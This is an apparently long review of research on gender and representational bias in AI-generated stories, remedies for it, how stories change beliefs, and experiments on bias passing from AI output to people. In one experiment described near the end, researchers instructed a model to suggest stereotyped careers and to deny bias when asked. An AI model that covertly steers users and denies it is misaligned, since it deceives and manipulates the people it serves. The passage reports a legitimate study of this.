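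Much of this disagreement is about the main character's gender. Matching it to the child's is the easiest choice to defend, because a parent notices it immediately and can change it with one word. The shifts in vocabulary and description are harder to justify, because a girl who prefers a heroine hasn't asked for a gentler one or for more detail about her appearance. Muthukumarana and colleagues' standard separates these cases well, because it allows meaningful personalisation, such as giving a daughter a heroine, but rules out narrower roles and abilities, such as making that heroine consistently less capable.

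A parent who tells the model that her daughter loves volcanoes gives it a much better basis for a story than the girl's gender. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not include interests in their prompts, but adding them would be a simple way to test the defence that gender differences in the stories are personalisation. If a daughter and a son who both loved volcanoes still got stories that differed in agency and communion, it would be hard to argue that the model was responding to what the children liked.

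## Talking animals and the limits of neutral language

Many bedtime stories are about animals, and because a writer can call an animal "it", a model can tell the whole story without giving the hero a gender. The six models that Finkley and colleagues tested did this in 57.2% of their 23,800 short animal stories. They used a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", in 38.2% of the stories and repeated a noun such as "the pig" or "the dog" in another 19%. When a story did give the animal a gender, it was male 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that "neutrality bites", meaning that a model that avoids gender to prevent bias can end up erasing female characters.

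The models differed a lot. The last column of the table leaves out the animals without a gender.

| | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
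| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, had the strongest male default. Mistral's model wrote only nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Sending the animal to a kitchen, a stereotypically feminine place, didn't raise the share of female animals, which was 1.8% there and 2.8% at the river.

The figures for human respondents come from 1,327 self-selected readers of *The Pudding*, who could win merchandise by taking part. The organisers described the survey as a study of "predictive tendencies" so that people wouldn't think about gender.

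The animals in the readers' stories only went to the river, so the models' river stories offer a closer comparison. In those stories, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female. By this comparison, the models wrote fewer male animals than people did, rather than about as many. Female animals were about five times rarer in the models' stories than in people's, slightly less than the sixfold difference that Finkley and colleagues report.

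### Did "it" replace "she"?

Neutral wording explains only part of the shortage of female animals. People gave a gender to 53.3% of their animals, and the models gave one to 34.4% of their river animals. If the models had differed from people only in replacing "he" and "she" with "it" at the same rate, 8.6% of their river animals would have been female, compared with 13.4% of people's animals. The actual figure was 2.8%, so something else accounts for more than half of the gap.

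The models often used neutral wording for cats, the animal people most often made female. Cats had no gender in 88.6% of the models' river stories and 52.7% of people's. But neutral wording can't explain why the models wrote so few female dogs, because at the river they gave dogs a gender more often than people did. Across all four settings, only 19 of the models' 3,400 dogs were female, while people made 12.7% of dogs female.

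The differences between models also count against the idea that using "it" for animals makes the male default worse. OLMo 3 avoided gender most, and its gendered animals came closest to the human mix. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least and mostly wrote more males. The study is good evidence that neutral wording leaves a male default in place, but weak evidence that it strengthens one.

### Why the researchers chose animals

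Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because children's books are full of them. Human authors also seem to be more biased about animals than about people. In research the team cites, girls and women became steadily more common in children's books during the twentieth century, but female animals did not. The team also suspected that developers had corrected stories about doctors, flight attendants and people in other jobs but had overlooked talking animals.

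The results fit this suspicion. GPT-4o wrote about 14 male animals for every female one, although it wrote more women than men in the occupation stories of Chen and colleagues. But the results also fit a simpler explanation. If human authors write mostly male animals, a model that imitates them will do the same, regardless of what its developer did about gender in stories about doctors.

Researchers would need stories about animals and about people, written by the same model before and after post-training, to tell these explanations apart. Finkley and colleagues acknowledge that they had no stories about people to compare. OLMo 3 would be a good model for such a test. In Gadhia and colleagues' study, however, its stories already had a surplus of women before any post-training, which counts somewhat against the suspicion.

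Finkley and colleagues also speculate that developers use neutral wording as a guardrail against bias. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers overlooked animals, unless a habit of avoiding gender in stories about people carried over to stories about animals. Ordinary English may be enough to explain the neutral wording, since people also left nearly half of their animals without a gender.

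### Ten stories about nurses

The neutral pronoun "it" doesn't work for human characters, so other remedies are meant to change the mix of characters. All of them face a problem unrelated to how well a model writes.

Suppose a publisher wants ten stories about nurses, five about women and five about men, and sends ten separate requests. Each story has one nurse, and either gender is fine. A model that always writes a typical nurse will produce ten women, just as it produces the same typical patient for every teacher. A model trained to avoid the stereotype in every story will produce ten men. Improving the individual stories won't get the publisher to five and five, because the model has no information about the other nine stories when it writes each one.

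Random choice would get closer. If a fair coin decided each nurse's gender, a set of ten would include between three and seven men 89% of the time, but exactly five only 25% of the time. If the publisher wanted to match the American workforce, in which about 12% of nurses are men, random choice at that rate would still make all ten nurses women in 28% of sets. To guarantee the mix, a person or program has to choose the genders for the whole set together.

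### Stating the mix in the prompt

The easiest remedy is an instruction such as "half of the characters should be men". But when the stories come from separate requests, the model has to choose each character's gender at random, which was also the difficulty when models invented patients.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked six models to write image-generator prompts describing a person in a coat. They made 1,000 separate requests to each model and specified that 49.5% of the people should be men. The actual share of men was 75.0% for GPT-4o and 2.8% for Llama 4 Scout. Newer models had similar trouble with plain random numbers. When 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had to draw one number per request, ten of them failed all 15 tests. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a "knowing-doing gap", because models understand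 the requested distribution but don't follow it.

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions on actual stories. Four small models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote about a day in the life of workers in 39 British and American occupations. Without an instruction, the share of women in an occupation was on average 32 to 38 percentage points away from an even split. An average gap of 50 points would mean that every occupation had only one gender. An instruction stating the desired percentages barely changed this gap for three of the models and reduced it to about 25 points for the smallest.

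A vaguer instruction to follow real-world statistics moved all four models further from those statistics. For British occupations, the larger Llama's error rose from 28 points to 46. The five large models that Xing and Gouliev tested also failed to match the racial distributions of diseases, despite instructions to follow them. A user who asks for only one story can't tell that the instruction isn't working.

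### Asking for the whole set at once

A model that writes about all ten nurses in one reply can take the earlier ones into account. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* tested this by requesting 24 stories at a time for each of 25 groups of occupations. The table gives the percentage of groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
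|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 44% | 32% | 40% |
| Request for an "equal and balanced" mix | 64% | 84% | 44% |
| The same request plus the model's explanation of its earlier imbalance | 84% | 68% | 32% |

For the last row, the researchers showed each model the counts from its first set, asked it to explain them, and put the explanation into a new prompt. This helped Claude, but one plain sentence about balance worked better for the other two models. (Each percentage represents only 25 sets, so the differences for GPT-4 Turbo amount to a few sets.)

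The drawback of requesting stories in sets is that each story is shorter. A request for one story often produced more than 800 words, but the stories in a set of 24 were typically one to three sentences long. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports the same problem with sets of eight, in which stories shrank to single sentences unless the prompt set a target of 400 words. A publisher can therefore avoid most of this shortening by asking for smaller sets and specifying the length.

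This remedy helps less when ten teachers each want one story. Each could ask for ten stories and pick one at random, but *Failure to Mix* (2025), which tested simple choices between two answers, suggests this may not produce the intended mix either.

### Choosing the character before the story

As with invented patients, choosing the character before the model starts writing is more dependable. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that does this for images. The user sets a target share for each group, the system multiplies each share by the number of images, and every image gets a prompt that names its group. For the ten nurses, an equal target would produce five prompts specifying a man and five specifying a woman. A target of 12% men would give 1.2, which rounds to one man.

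In Nizam and Davis's test of four image generators, skin tones moved towards the declared targets. The closest test on stories, by Masoudian and colleagues, assigned traits instead of gender. They gave models randomly chosen attributes for children's stories, such as a personality trait or a kind of ending, with stereotypically male and female traits in balance. In GPT-4o's stories, the gap between the male and female shares of gendered words fell from 43 percentage points to 28 with one attribute, 26 with two and 29 with six.

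Varying the traits therefore narrowed the gap, but well over half of it remained. Asking for a heroine directly would be a better way to get more heroines than relying on random traits.

Naming the gender can also make gender look like part of the assignment. A quota corrects only the number of women and men, not the differences Mickel and colleagues found in how models describe them.

### Retraining the model

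Jiang and colleagues also tried to build the choice into the model. They added a special symbol for each gender to its vocabulary, to be placed before the text. One part of the training adjusts the probability of each symbol to match a target, and another rewards the model when the text that follows agrees with the symbol. To produce an answer, the system draws a symbol at random and the model continues from it.

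They compared this with two standard methods: fine-tuning on examples that already have the right mix, and direct preference optimization, the preference training used for the OLMo models. These are the results for the larger Qwen model on British occupations, with an even split as the target:

| Method | Error when the prompt asks for a gender directly (points) | Error in stories (points) |
|---|---|---|
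| No change | 31 | 34 |
| Percentages in the prompt | 33 | 36 |
| Fine-tuning on a balanced set | 8 | 34 |
| Direct preference optimization | 50 | 31 |
| Symbols | 5 | 34 |

The symbols almost solved the problem for direct questions but did not help with the stories. After preference training, the answers to direct questions gave only one gender for each occupation, which is the largest possible error.

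Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and jobs become harder to override in longer text. But the same symbols did help with the stories' tone. When the target was an equal mix of positive, negative and neutral stories, the larger Llama's error fell by more than a third.

This remedy requires access to the model itself, which developers have but users of commercial chatbots don't. Developers may succeed with larger models where Jiang and colleagues failed with small ones, but they would have to choose a target in advance for everyone who uses the model.

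### Which mix to aim for

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create a chief executive in the United States 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women, so the surplus of women in stories about jobs persists in some 2026 models. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of the population, so all six models had too many women whether the standard is the real job, the population or an equal split. A developer who wanted to fix this would still need to know whether to aim for a third or a half.

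The argument for matching the workforce is accuracy. Jiang and colleagues point out that real distributions contain factual information, which matters in fields such as medicine. A historical novel or a simulation of a labour market might also need real distributions. Zheng and colleagues see no reason to use them by default in other fiction. The current workforce partly results from unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination, and a story can portray a chief executive's work accurately whatever the character's gender.

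They prefer population shares for this kind of prompt. They argue that a user who requests a chief executive in the United States is asking for an invented member of American society, and that every resident has an equal claim to be represented. About half of the chief executives and about half of the nurses would then be women. They present this as a choice that others can reject, and they don't consider it neutral.

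Population shares and equal shares are practically the same for gender, but very different for race, religion and sexual orientation. If characters matched the population, a group that makes up 1% of it would be missing from a set of ten stories about 90% of the time. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* prefers equal shares because they guarantee that small groups are visible.

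Equal shares are a problematic target because they depend on how someone defines the categories. That paper used four ethnic groups with a target of 25% each, and it counted Asians and Pacific Islanders as one group. Counting them separately would have given each of the five groups a target of 20% and raised the combined target for Asians and Pacific Islanders from 25% to 40%.

The choice makes a large difference to a model's score. Zheng and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means that two distributions are identical and 1 means that they don't overlap. Replacing population shares with equal shares changed the score for a typical combination of country, job and trait by about 0.3. On average, though, all six models were far from both targets, at 0.51 to 0.61 from population shares and 0.46 to 0.56 from equal ones. (The prompts for this test required the models to state each character's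 race, religion and sexual orientation.)

Some people would go beyond equality and write deliberate counter-stereotypes. If the aim is to correct what a child has already read, an even split between men and women does very little. Suppose a child has met 90 nurses in stories, all of them women. Ten more stories with an even split would raise the share of men to 5%, and ten stories about male nurses would raise it only to 10%.

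Zheng and colleagues reply that a corrective rule isn't a usable target until someone states its purpose, which groups it covers and how large the adjustment should be. These details matter because a policy of countering stereotypes could explain the female chief executives but not the nurses, nearly all of whom were women in the stories that Menz and colleagues collected from older models. The same policy applied to nurses would have made most of them men.

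## How stories change beliefs, and why that matters for judging harm

Stories about male nurses can counter the stories a child has already heard only if stories change what children believe about nurses. Psychologists have tested human-written stories, films and radio dramas on audiences for decades, and have found that on average they change beliefs and attitudes, usually by a modest amount. It is much less certain how long the change lasts.

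### Why readers argue less with a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave students a nine-page story called "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Readers could easily conclude that hospitals should restrict their psychiatric patients, although the text, which comes from a book about the physiology of dying, doesn't argue for this. Students who became more absorbed in the story tended to agree more with that conclusion.

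Green and Brock call this absorption *narrative transportation*. It combines attention, mental images and emotion, and it makes readers less aware of their surroundings and of facts that contradict the story. Green and Brock measured it by asking readers to rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", from 1 to 7.

They suggest several reasons why absorption would change beliefs. Readers are likely to object to an explicit claim, such as "psychiatric patients need supervision". A story usually implies its claims and is presented as entertainment, so readers have less reason to argue, and absorbed readers don't want to stop and check. A vivid story can also feel like personal experience, and readers may be influenced by the views of characters they like.

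To test whether absorbed readers are less critical, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through the story and circle any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 passages on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no consistent difference to readers' beliefs, so knowing that a story is invented may do little to stop it from changing what readers believe.

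Much of this evidence is correlational. In the first two experiments, everyone read the same story, and Green and Brock compared the more absorbed readers with the less absorbed ones. On a 120-point scale of support for restricting psychiatric patients, the two groups differed by 8.5 points in one experiment and about 3 in the other. Absorbed readers might have held these views already. A follow-up with 50 students makes that less likely, because beliefs measured weeks earlier did not predict who became absorbed. In their last experiment, the researchers used a different story and gave some readers instructions that reduced absorption. Those readers' beliefs matched the story less. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, although the instructions may have changed how people read in other ways.

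Later research supports the idea that people argue less with stories. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined nine experiments and found that stories met 0.21 standard deviations less resistance than other messages. The average person who received a story was less resistant than about 58% of people who received another kind of message.

But absorption may explain only a small part of why stories persuade. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, estimated that it accounted for less than a tenth of stories' advantage over other messages. This estimate is rough because they had few studies to work with.

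Transportation is also more relevant to some stereotypes than to others. It could help explain how a story about a dangerous psychiatric patient makes readers more fearful. It seems to matter less for a nurse called Sarah, because no reader would object to her. She might influence readers by adding one more female nurse to those they remember.

Many of the machine-written stories in the audits may not be absorbing. When Green and Brock replaced the murder in a story with a clown blowing bubbles, the average absorption score fell from 74 to 62. The stories that Shieh and colleagues collected had at most 100 words, which leaves little room for suspense.

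### How much stories change minds

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television, radio and podcasts, with 24,380 participants. Its main analysis compared people who received a story with people who received nothing or something unrelated. The last column of the table shows where someone who started in the middle of the group would end up, assuming opinions follow a bell curve.

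| | Effect (standard deviations) | New position, starting from the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.24 | 59th |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 62nd |
| Behavior | 0.21 | 58th |
| Perceived norms | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.32 | 63rd |
| Field experiments | 0.11 | 54th |

The field experiments are the most relevant to ordinary reading because people encountered the stories in more natural settings. Their average effect was about a third the size found in laboratories, and its margin of error includes zero.

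The result for perceived norms is also relevant, because perceived norms include beliefs about what other people usually do, which resemble beliefs about who usually does which job. The estimate is close to zero, but only eight studies measured norms, so a moderate effect is still possible.

A bedtime story about a nurse may change beliefs even if it isn't meant to persuade anyone. In Rahmani and colleagues' analysis, stories made mainly to entertain had about the same effect (0.24) as stories made to educate or persuade (0.23). However, researchers tested the entertaining stories mostly in laboratories, where effects tend to be larger, so the comparison may overstate their influence.

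Rahmani and colleagues left out printed stories, and other reviews disagree about whether these persuade people. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding beliefs that match it, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect did not depend on the medium. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a much smaller correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. In that review, audio and video stories had significant effects, but printed ones did not.

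According to Oschatz and Marker, the health result measures how much more persuasive stories are than other health messages, rather than how persuasive they are compared with no message. That is a harder test, which partly explains why the result is smaller. In their review, they made the same kind of comparison and found an advantage of 0.14 for stories. Printed stories had a larger advantage than audio and video, but the difference could have been chance, so it is unclear whether printed stories are less persuasive.

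Stories don't always persuade better than facts. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 reviews and found an overall advantage for stories, but mixed results when stories were compared with statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. If this also applies to children and jobs, telling a child that about one American nurse in eight is a man could correct a false belief better than a story about a male nurse, but the story might do more to make a boy want to become a nurse.

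### Children's beliefs about jobs

Experiments suggest that stories can change children's ideas about who does which job. In *Attitude Changes in Children After Exposure to Stories About Women in Traditional or Nontraditional Occupations* (Ashby and Wittmaier, 1978), fourth-grade girls listened to stories about women in either traditional or nontraditional jobs. Those who heard about women in nontraditional jobs were more likely to consider traditionally male jobs suitable for women.

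The effect may not extend far beyond what the story shows. In *Children's Reactions to Textbook Stories in Which Females Are Portrayed in Traditionally Male Roles*, Scott and Feldman-Summers (1979) found that such stories led children to think that more girls could do the activities shown, but did not change their views of other activities. A story about a male nurse might therefore do little to change readers' views of male secretaries.

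*Positive Images* (Johnston and Ettema, 1982) evaluated the effects of a longer exposure, to *Freestyle*, an American television series meant to broaden the career ideas of children aged 9 to 12. Beliefs changed most when classes watched the series and discussed it with a teacher, and some changes were still measurable nine months later. The discussions may have contributed as much as the programmes.

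These studies are decades old, and they tested stories that challenge a stereotype. We can't reverse the results to estimate the effect of stories that confirm one. A story about a male nurse gives new information to a child who thinks all nurses are women, but a story about a female nurse can't make that child much more convinced.

By the same reasoning, some machine-written stories could broaden children's ideas. The GPT-4 stories in Menz and colleagues' study include many female surgeons, so a child who read them might become more open to women in surgery but learn nothing new about nurses.

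### How quickly the change fades

In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) held a contest between 17 methods of reducing implicit preferences for white people over Black people. They measured these preferences with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort faces and words as quickly as they can. Participants are said to have an implicit preference for white people if they respond faster when white faces share a key with good words and Black faces with bad words than when the pairings are reversed.

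The most effective method was a vivid counter-stereotypical story told in the second person. In it, the reader is walking home late at night when a white man attacks them and locks them in the trunk of his car. When he attacks again, a young Black man knocks him out and saves the reader.

Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) then tested whether the change lasted, in two studies with 6,321 students. Students who had just read the story showed an implicit preference for white people that was 0.52 standard deviations lower than that of students who had read nothing. When the students took the test again, usually a few days later, the difference was only 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. Eight other methods also worked immediately, but none had a reliable effect after the delay. Students' stated racial preferences didn't change even at first.

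The immediate result may also overstate how much the story changed people's attitudes. The researchers told readers that the test was supposed to link "Black" with "good" and "white" with "bad", and asked them to keep the story in mind while taking it. They taught another group to fake the test by slowing down and speeding up. Faking changed the scores by 1.03 standard deviations, twice as much as the story did, so scores can change a lot without any change in attitude.

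Other kinds of change seem to last longer. In Rahmani and colleagues' analysis, the average effect was 0.27 immediately and 0.20 between a week and two years later. These averages come from different studies, so they don't show that people kept three-quarters of the initial change. Nearly all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects found a decline. Many of these experiments used whole films or series and asked about stated beliefs, which may be more durable than reaction times after one short story.

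Oschatz and Marker's result is weaker evidence that a story's effect lasts than it may seem, because it compares stories with other kinds of message. They found that a single story was more persuasive than another kind of message by 0.14 standard deviations at first and by 0.16 at a later measurement, taken about two months afterwards on average. The effects of both messages may have faded in that time. If a story's effect fell from 0.40 to 0.20 and a leaflet's fell from 0.26 to 0.04, the story's advantage would still rise from 0.14 to 0.16, even though the story had lost half its effect.

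### What repetition could add

A single story may be harmless if its effect fades within days, but children hear stories repeatedly. Suppose each story changes a belief by an amount *c*, and a fraction *r* of the change remains when the child hears the next story. After many stories, the total change approaches *c* + *cr* + *cr*² + …, which equals *c*/(1 − *r*).

A story's small influence can add up to a trivial or substantial effect over many stories, depending on how much of it remains when the reader starts the next one. If 13% remains each time, roughly the share left in Lai and colleagues' follow-up, the total never exceeds 1.15 times the effect of one story. If 95% remains, the total approaches 20 times that effect.

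The formula assumes that every story has the same effect, which is probably wrong. The tenth story about a female nurse may change a child's beliefs much less than the first. Later stories could also have more effect than the first, if a child only notices a pattern after several examples.

There is little direct evidence on which is closer to the truth. Lai and colleagues cite a review in which only 22 of 585 experiments on implicit associations followed people beyond a single session, and 9 of those 22 found clear lasting change. They also mention that implicit preferences may be so stable because people keep receiving the same messages from their culture. If so, the effect of one unusual story would fade quickly because so many ordinary ones contradict it, while a stereotyped story would fit in with the rest.

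To test whether stereotyped stories change children's beliefs, researchers would need to randomly assign families to different collections of stories and follow the children for months. Comparing children who hear many stereotyped stories with children who hear few wouldn't be enough, because parents who choose traditional stories may also teach traditional views in other ways.

### Harm without a change of belief

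Some researchers think a depiction can be harmful even if it changes nobody's beliefs. *Language (Technology) is Power*, a 2020 review by Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, recommends treating representational harms as harmful in their own right. On this view, a model that almost never includes Native Americans in its stories harms them by failing to represent them as equal members of society, and researchers can identify that harm without surveying readers.

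A practical argument for this view is that effects on beliefs are slow and hard to trace. If developers had to wait for proof of them, they could leave demeaning stories in place for years. A moral argument is that an insult can be wrong even when the person it targets dismisses it and no listener believes it.

It is hard to decide which depictions are wrong. A racial slur is demeaning in a single story, but a male surgeon isn't. If 380 of 400 surgeons are men and each reader sees only one story, only someone auditing the model sees the pattern. One could argue that the model still treats women unfairly as a group, though this gives little help in deciding whether having too few female pigs is as serious as portraying a character named Jamal as grateful and helpless.

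Other researchers look for harm in the people affected. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that definitions should cover effects on thoughts and feelings as well as behavior. Under this broader definition, a story could be harmful because it makes a reader feel ashamed, even if the reader acts no differently. Researchers therefore have to study people as well as texts.

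Speech act theory makes a related distinction between what someone does with words, such as insulting a person, and how the words affect those who hear them. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) uses this theory to define representational harms more precisely. It also separates disagreements about what the concept means from disagreements about whether a test measures it well. Two researchers could accept every count in Shieh and colleagues' study and still disagree about whether the counts measure harm, and collecting more stories wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

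### What people find harmful

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, studied stereotyped mistakes in photo search, such as a program finding an oven that isn't there in a picture of a woman. They first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically associated with women or men.

Only 13 objects, including handbags for women and trucks for men, were called stereotypical by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody called keyboards stereotypical, although earlier researchers had treated a link between keyboards and men as a stereotype. Researchers who rely on their own intuitions may therefore count associations that most people don't consider stereotypes.

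An association could also be stereotypical without seeming very harmful. Among the objects most associated with women, participants rated the link with ovens as the most harmful and the link with hair dryers as the least. The reason they gave most often for calling an association harmful was that it implied people shouldn't do something, such as men cooking dinner. They mentioned negative traits less often. This fits disabled readers' objection to the praise for Emily's coffee.

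Wang and colleagues showed people search results with different kinds of mistakes. They distinguished *pragmatic harm*, a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behavior towards a group, from *experiential harm*, negative feelings that people report. Mistakes that reinforced stereotypes caused little immediate pragmatic harm but clear experiential harm, especially among women.

Feelings aren't a perfect guide either. Men tended to find it more harmful when the program mistakenly detected cosmetics on a man than on a woman. A developer who tried only to minimise upset would avoid showing men with cosmetics, which would preserve the stereotype. Similarly, a story about a male nurse could annoy some readers because it challenges what they believe. Wang and colleagues conclude that harm can't be the only guide to fairness and that developers should ask who experiences it and why.

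### A worked estimate

A rough calculation can show what we would need to know to measure the effect of a skew on people's lives. Suppose a model writes bedtime stories in which every nurse is a woman, and the concern is that boys will rule out nursing as a career. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

1. *Readers.* One million boys hear the model's stories for a year.
2. *Skew.* Each boy hears 20 stories with a nurse. All 20 nurses are women, compared with 18 in the stories he would otherwise have heard. That makes two extra stories with a female nurse per boy, or 2 million in total.
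3. *Change per exposure.* Each extra story has a 0.5% chance of convincing a boy that nursing isn't for men. This changes the minds of 10,000 boys.
4. *Persistence.* 10% of them still believe it when they choose a career, which leaves 1,000.
5. *Consequence.* 2% of those would otherwise have become nurses, so the skew costs 20 boys that career.

The second step compares the model's stories with the stories they replaced. If both had only female nurses, the model would have added no skew, and the estimate would be zero.

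Because the estimate is a product, doubling any of the numbers doubles the result. The unknown that matters most is therefore the one with the widest range of plausible values. The next table varies one number at a time, again using invented ranges:

| Quantity | Low to high | Boys who lose a nursing career |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who hear the stories | 500,000 to 2 million | 10 to 40 |
| Stories with a nurse, per boy | 10 to 40 | 10 to 40 |
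| Extra share of female nurses | 8 to 12 points | 16 to 24 |
| Chance that an extra story changes a belief | 0.05% to 1% | 2 to 40 |
| Share of changed beliefs that persist | 0.1% to 50% | 0.2 to 100 |
| Share who would have become nurses | 0.5% to 5% | 5 to 50 |

Persistence affects the estimate by far the most, with a 500-fold difference between its low and high results. I gave it the widest range because one effect nearly disappeared within days, while researchers could still measure others months later, and none of these studies followed children until they chose a career. The skew has the narrowest range because audits can measure it with thousands of stories. Following a few hundred children for several years would therefore improve the estimate much more than auditing another 10,000 stories about nurses.

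Repetition complicates this, because if boys keep hearing such stories until they choose a career, new stories can renew the belief as it fades. The estimate also leaves out boys who become more interested in nursing because of other stories, and girls who feel pressure to choose it.

The number of readers alone is a poor guide to the size of the harm. Suppose 10,000 medical students each see five extra teaching cases that link a disease to the wrong kind of patient. If each case has the same 0.5% chance of changing a belief, and 10% of those changes last, 25 students would become doctors who suspect the disease too late in patients who don't fit the stereotype. If each of them later sees four such patients, 100 people get a late diagnosis. This invented example has a hundredth of the audience but five times as many people harmed, and a late diagnosis can be much worse than a different career.

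Experiential harm is simpler to calculate because it doesn't depend on whether a story's effect lasts. If a million disabled people read a story like Emily's and 1% feel insulted, that is 10,000 insulted people, even if they all forget the story by the next morning. Someone who considers the depiction wrong in itself doesn't need that count to conclude that the story should be fixed, though the number of readers might affect how urgently a developer should fix it.

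## Experiments on people exposed to biased AI output

The least certain numbers in the invented estimate about nursing were the chance that a story changes a belief and the share of changed beliefs that last. A few experiments have tested people who saw biased AI output for *bias transfer*, in which a skew in a model's output passes into what people believe, choose or write. The evidence for it is fairly good for writing and choosing, but much weaker for believing. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers set the bias themselves instead of using a model's normal output.

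### Career plans written with a biased assistant

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to recommend a career for a fictional graduate and explain the choice in at least 200 words. Each student read one of four short biographies that mixed achievements with acts of care. In one, the graduate had won a regional hackathon and spent three months helping rural women gain confidence in English. About half the students read about a man and half about a woman, but only the name and pronouns differed.

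The researchers randomly assigned 123 students to three groups. Forty wrote alone, 41 used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B instructed to avoid stereotypes, and 42 used the same model instructed to suggest stereotypical jobs and to deny being biased if asked. A recommendation counted as stereotypical if more than 60% of American workers in that job shared the graduate's gender. A program also measured the share of sentences in each essay that described the graduate as acting, achieving or leading.

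| | Stereotypical jobs | Agency, essays about men | Agency, essays about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 75% | 63% |
| Model told to avoid stereotypes | 39% | 68% | 64% |
| Model told to stereotype | 71% | 72% | 48% |

The biased model changed how students wrote about women but had little effect on how they wrote about men. Students who used it recommended stereotypical jobs 26 percentage points more often than students who wrote alone. The margin of error was about 21 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 47 points.

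The 39% is easy to misread because the measure counts a male-dominated job as stereotypical for a man but not for a woman. A group that recommended such jobs to everyone would therefore score only about 50%. Students who used the neutral model recommended them to 62% of the men and 60% of the women.

A larger limitation is that no group used the model without an instruction about gender. The experiment therefore shows that students can pick up a strong bias from an assistant, but not how much they would pick up from one without such an instruction. Hossain and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023), who found no transfer of bias when students wrote peer reviews with German-language suggestions. That assistant had no measurable gender bias to pass on.

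The essays also don't show what the students believed. When the biased model wrote career plans by itself, 74% of its recommendations were stereotypical, close to the students' 71%, so many students may have accepted its advice. None of them reported anything unusual about the suggestions, but the question was optional. Hossain and colleagues conclude that students can internalise stereotypes without noticing, but they didn't test the students' views of women and work afterwards.

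### Word suggestions for people writing stories

Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, studied people writing fiction rather than reading it. They built a web page that imitated a phone keyboard and asked people to continue seven story openings, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Of the 414 people in the analysis, 340 saw up to three suggestions for the next word, and 74 saw none. The suggestions came from a small Llama 2 model instructed to follow a stereotype in some stories and contradict it in others.

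The table gives the percentage of characters who matched the stereotype, leaving out those whose gender the writer never revealed. The stereotype was a man for the president, detective and doctor, and a partner of the other gender for Joe and Sherry, who were each getting married.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 94% | 97% | 70% |
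| Detective | 87% | 91% | 58% |
| Doctor | 86% | 88% | 55% |
| Joe's partner | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| Sherry's partner | 85% | 89% | 59% |

Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference in any row. Without suggestions, people already wrote 85% to 94% of characters in line with the stereotype, depending on the role, so there was little room for an increase. The group without suggestions was also small. For detectives, the margin of error on the comparison is about 9 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase of 4 points.

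Counter-stereotypical suggestions had a significant effect for everyone except Joe's partner. The stereotypical choice was still more common in every row, even though every gendered suggestion was meant to favor the opposite choice.

Writers also accepted only some of what the model suggested. When it suggested a threatening president, only 8 of 162 stories had one. Suggestions of a threatening woman led to more female presidents, but they were benevolent.

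People writing without AI suggestions showed some of the same patterns as the models in the audits. They were more likely to make an untrustworthy detective a man and a trustworthy one a woman. In Menz and colleagues' study, GPT-4 similarly made nearly all of its arrogant doctors men. A writer who accepts a suggestion that fits these patterns might therefore have written the same thing without it.

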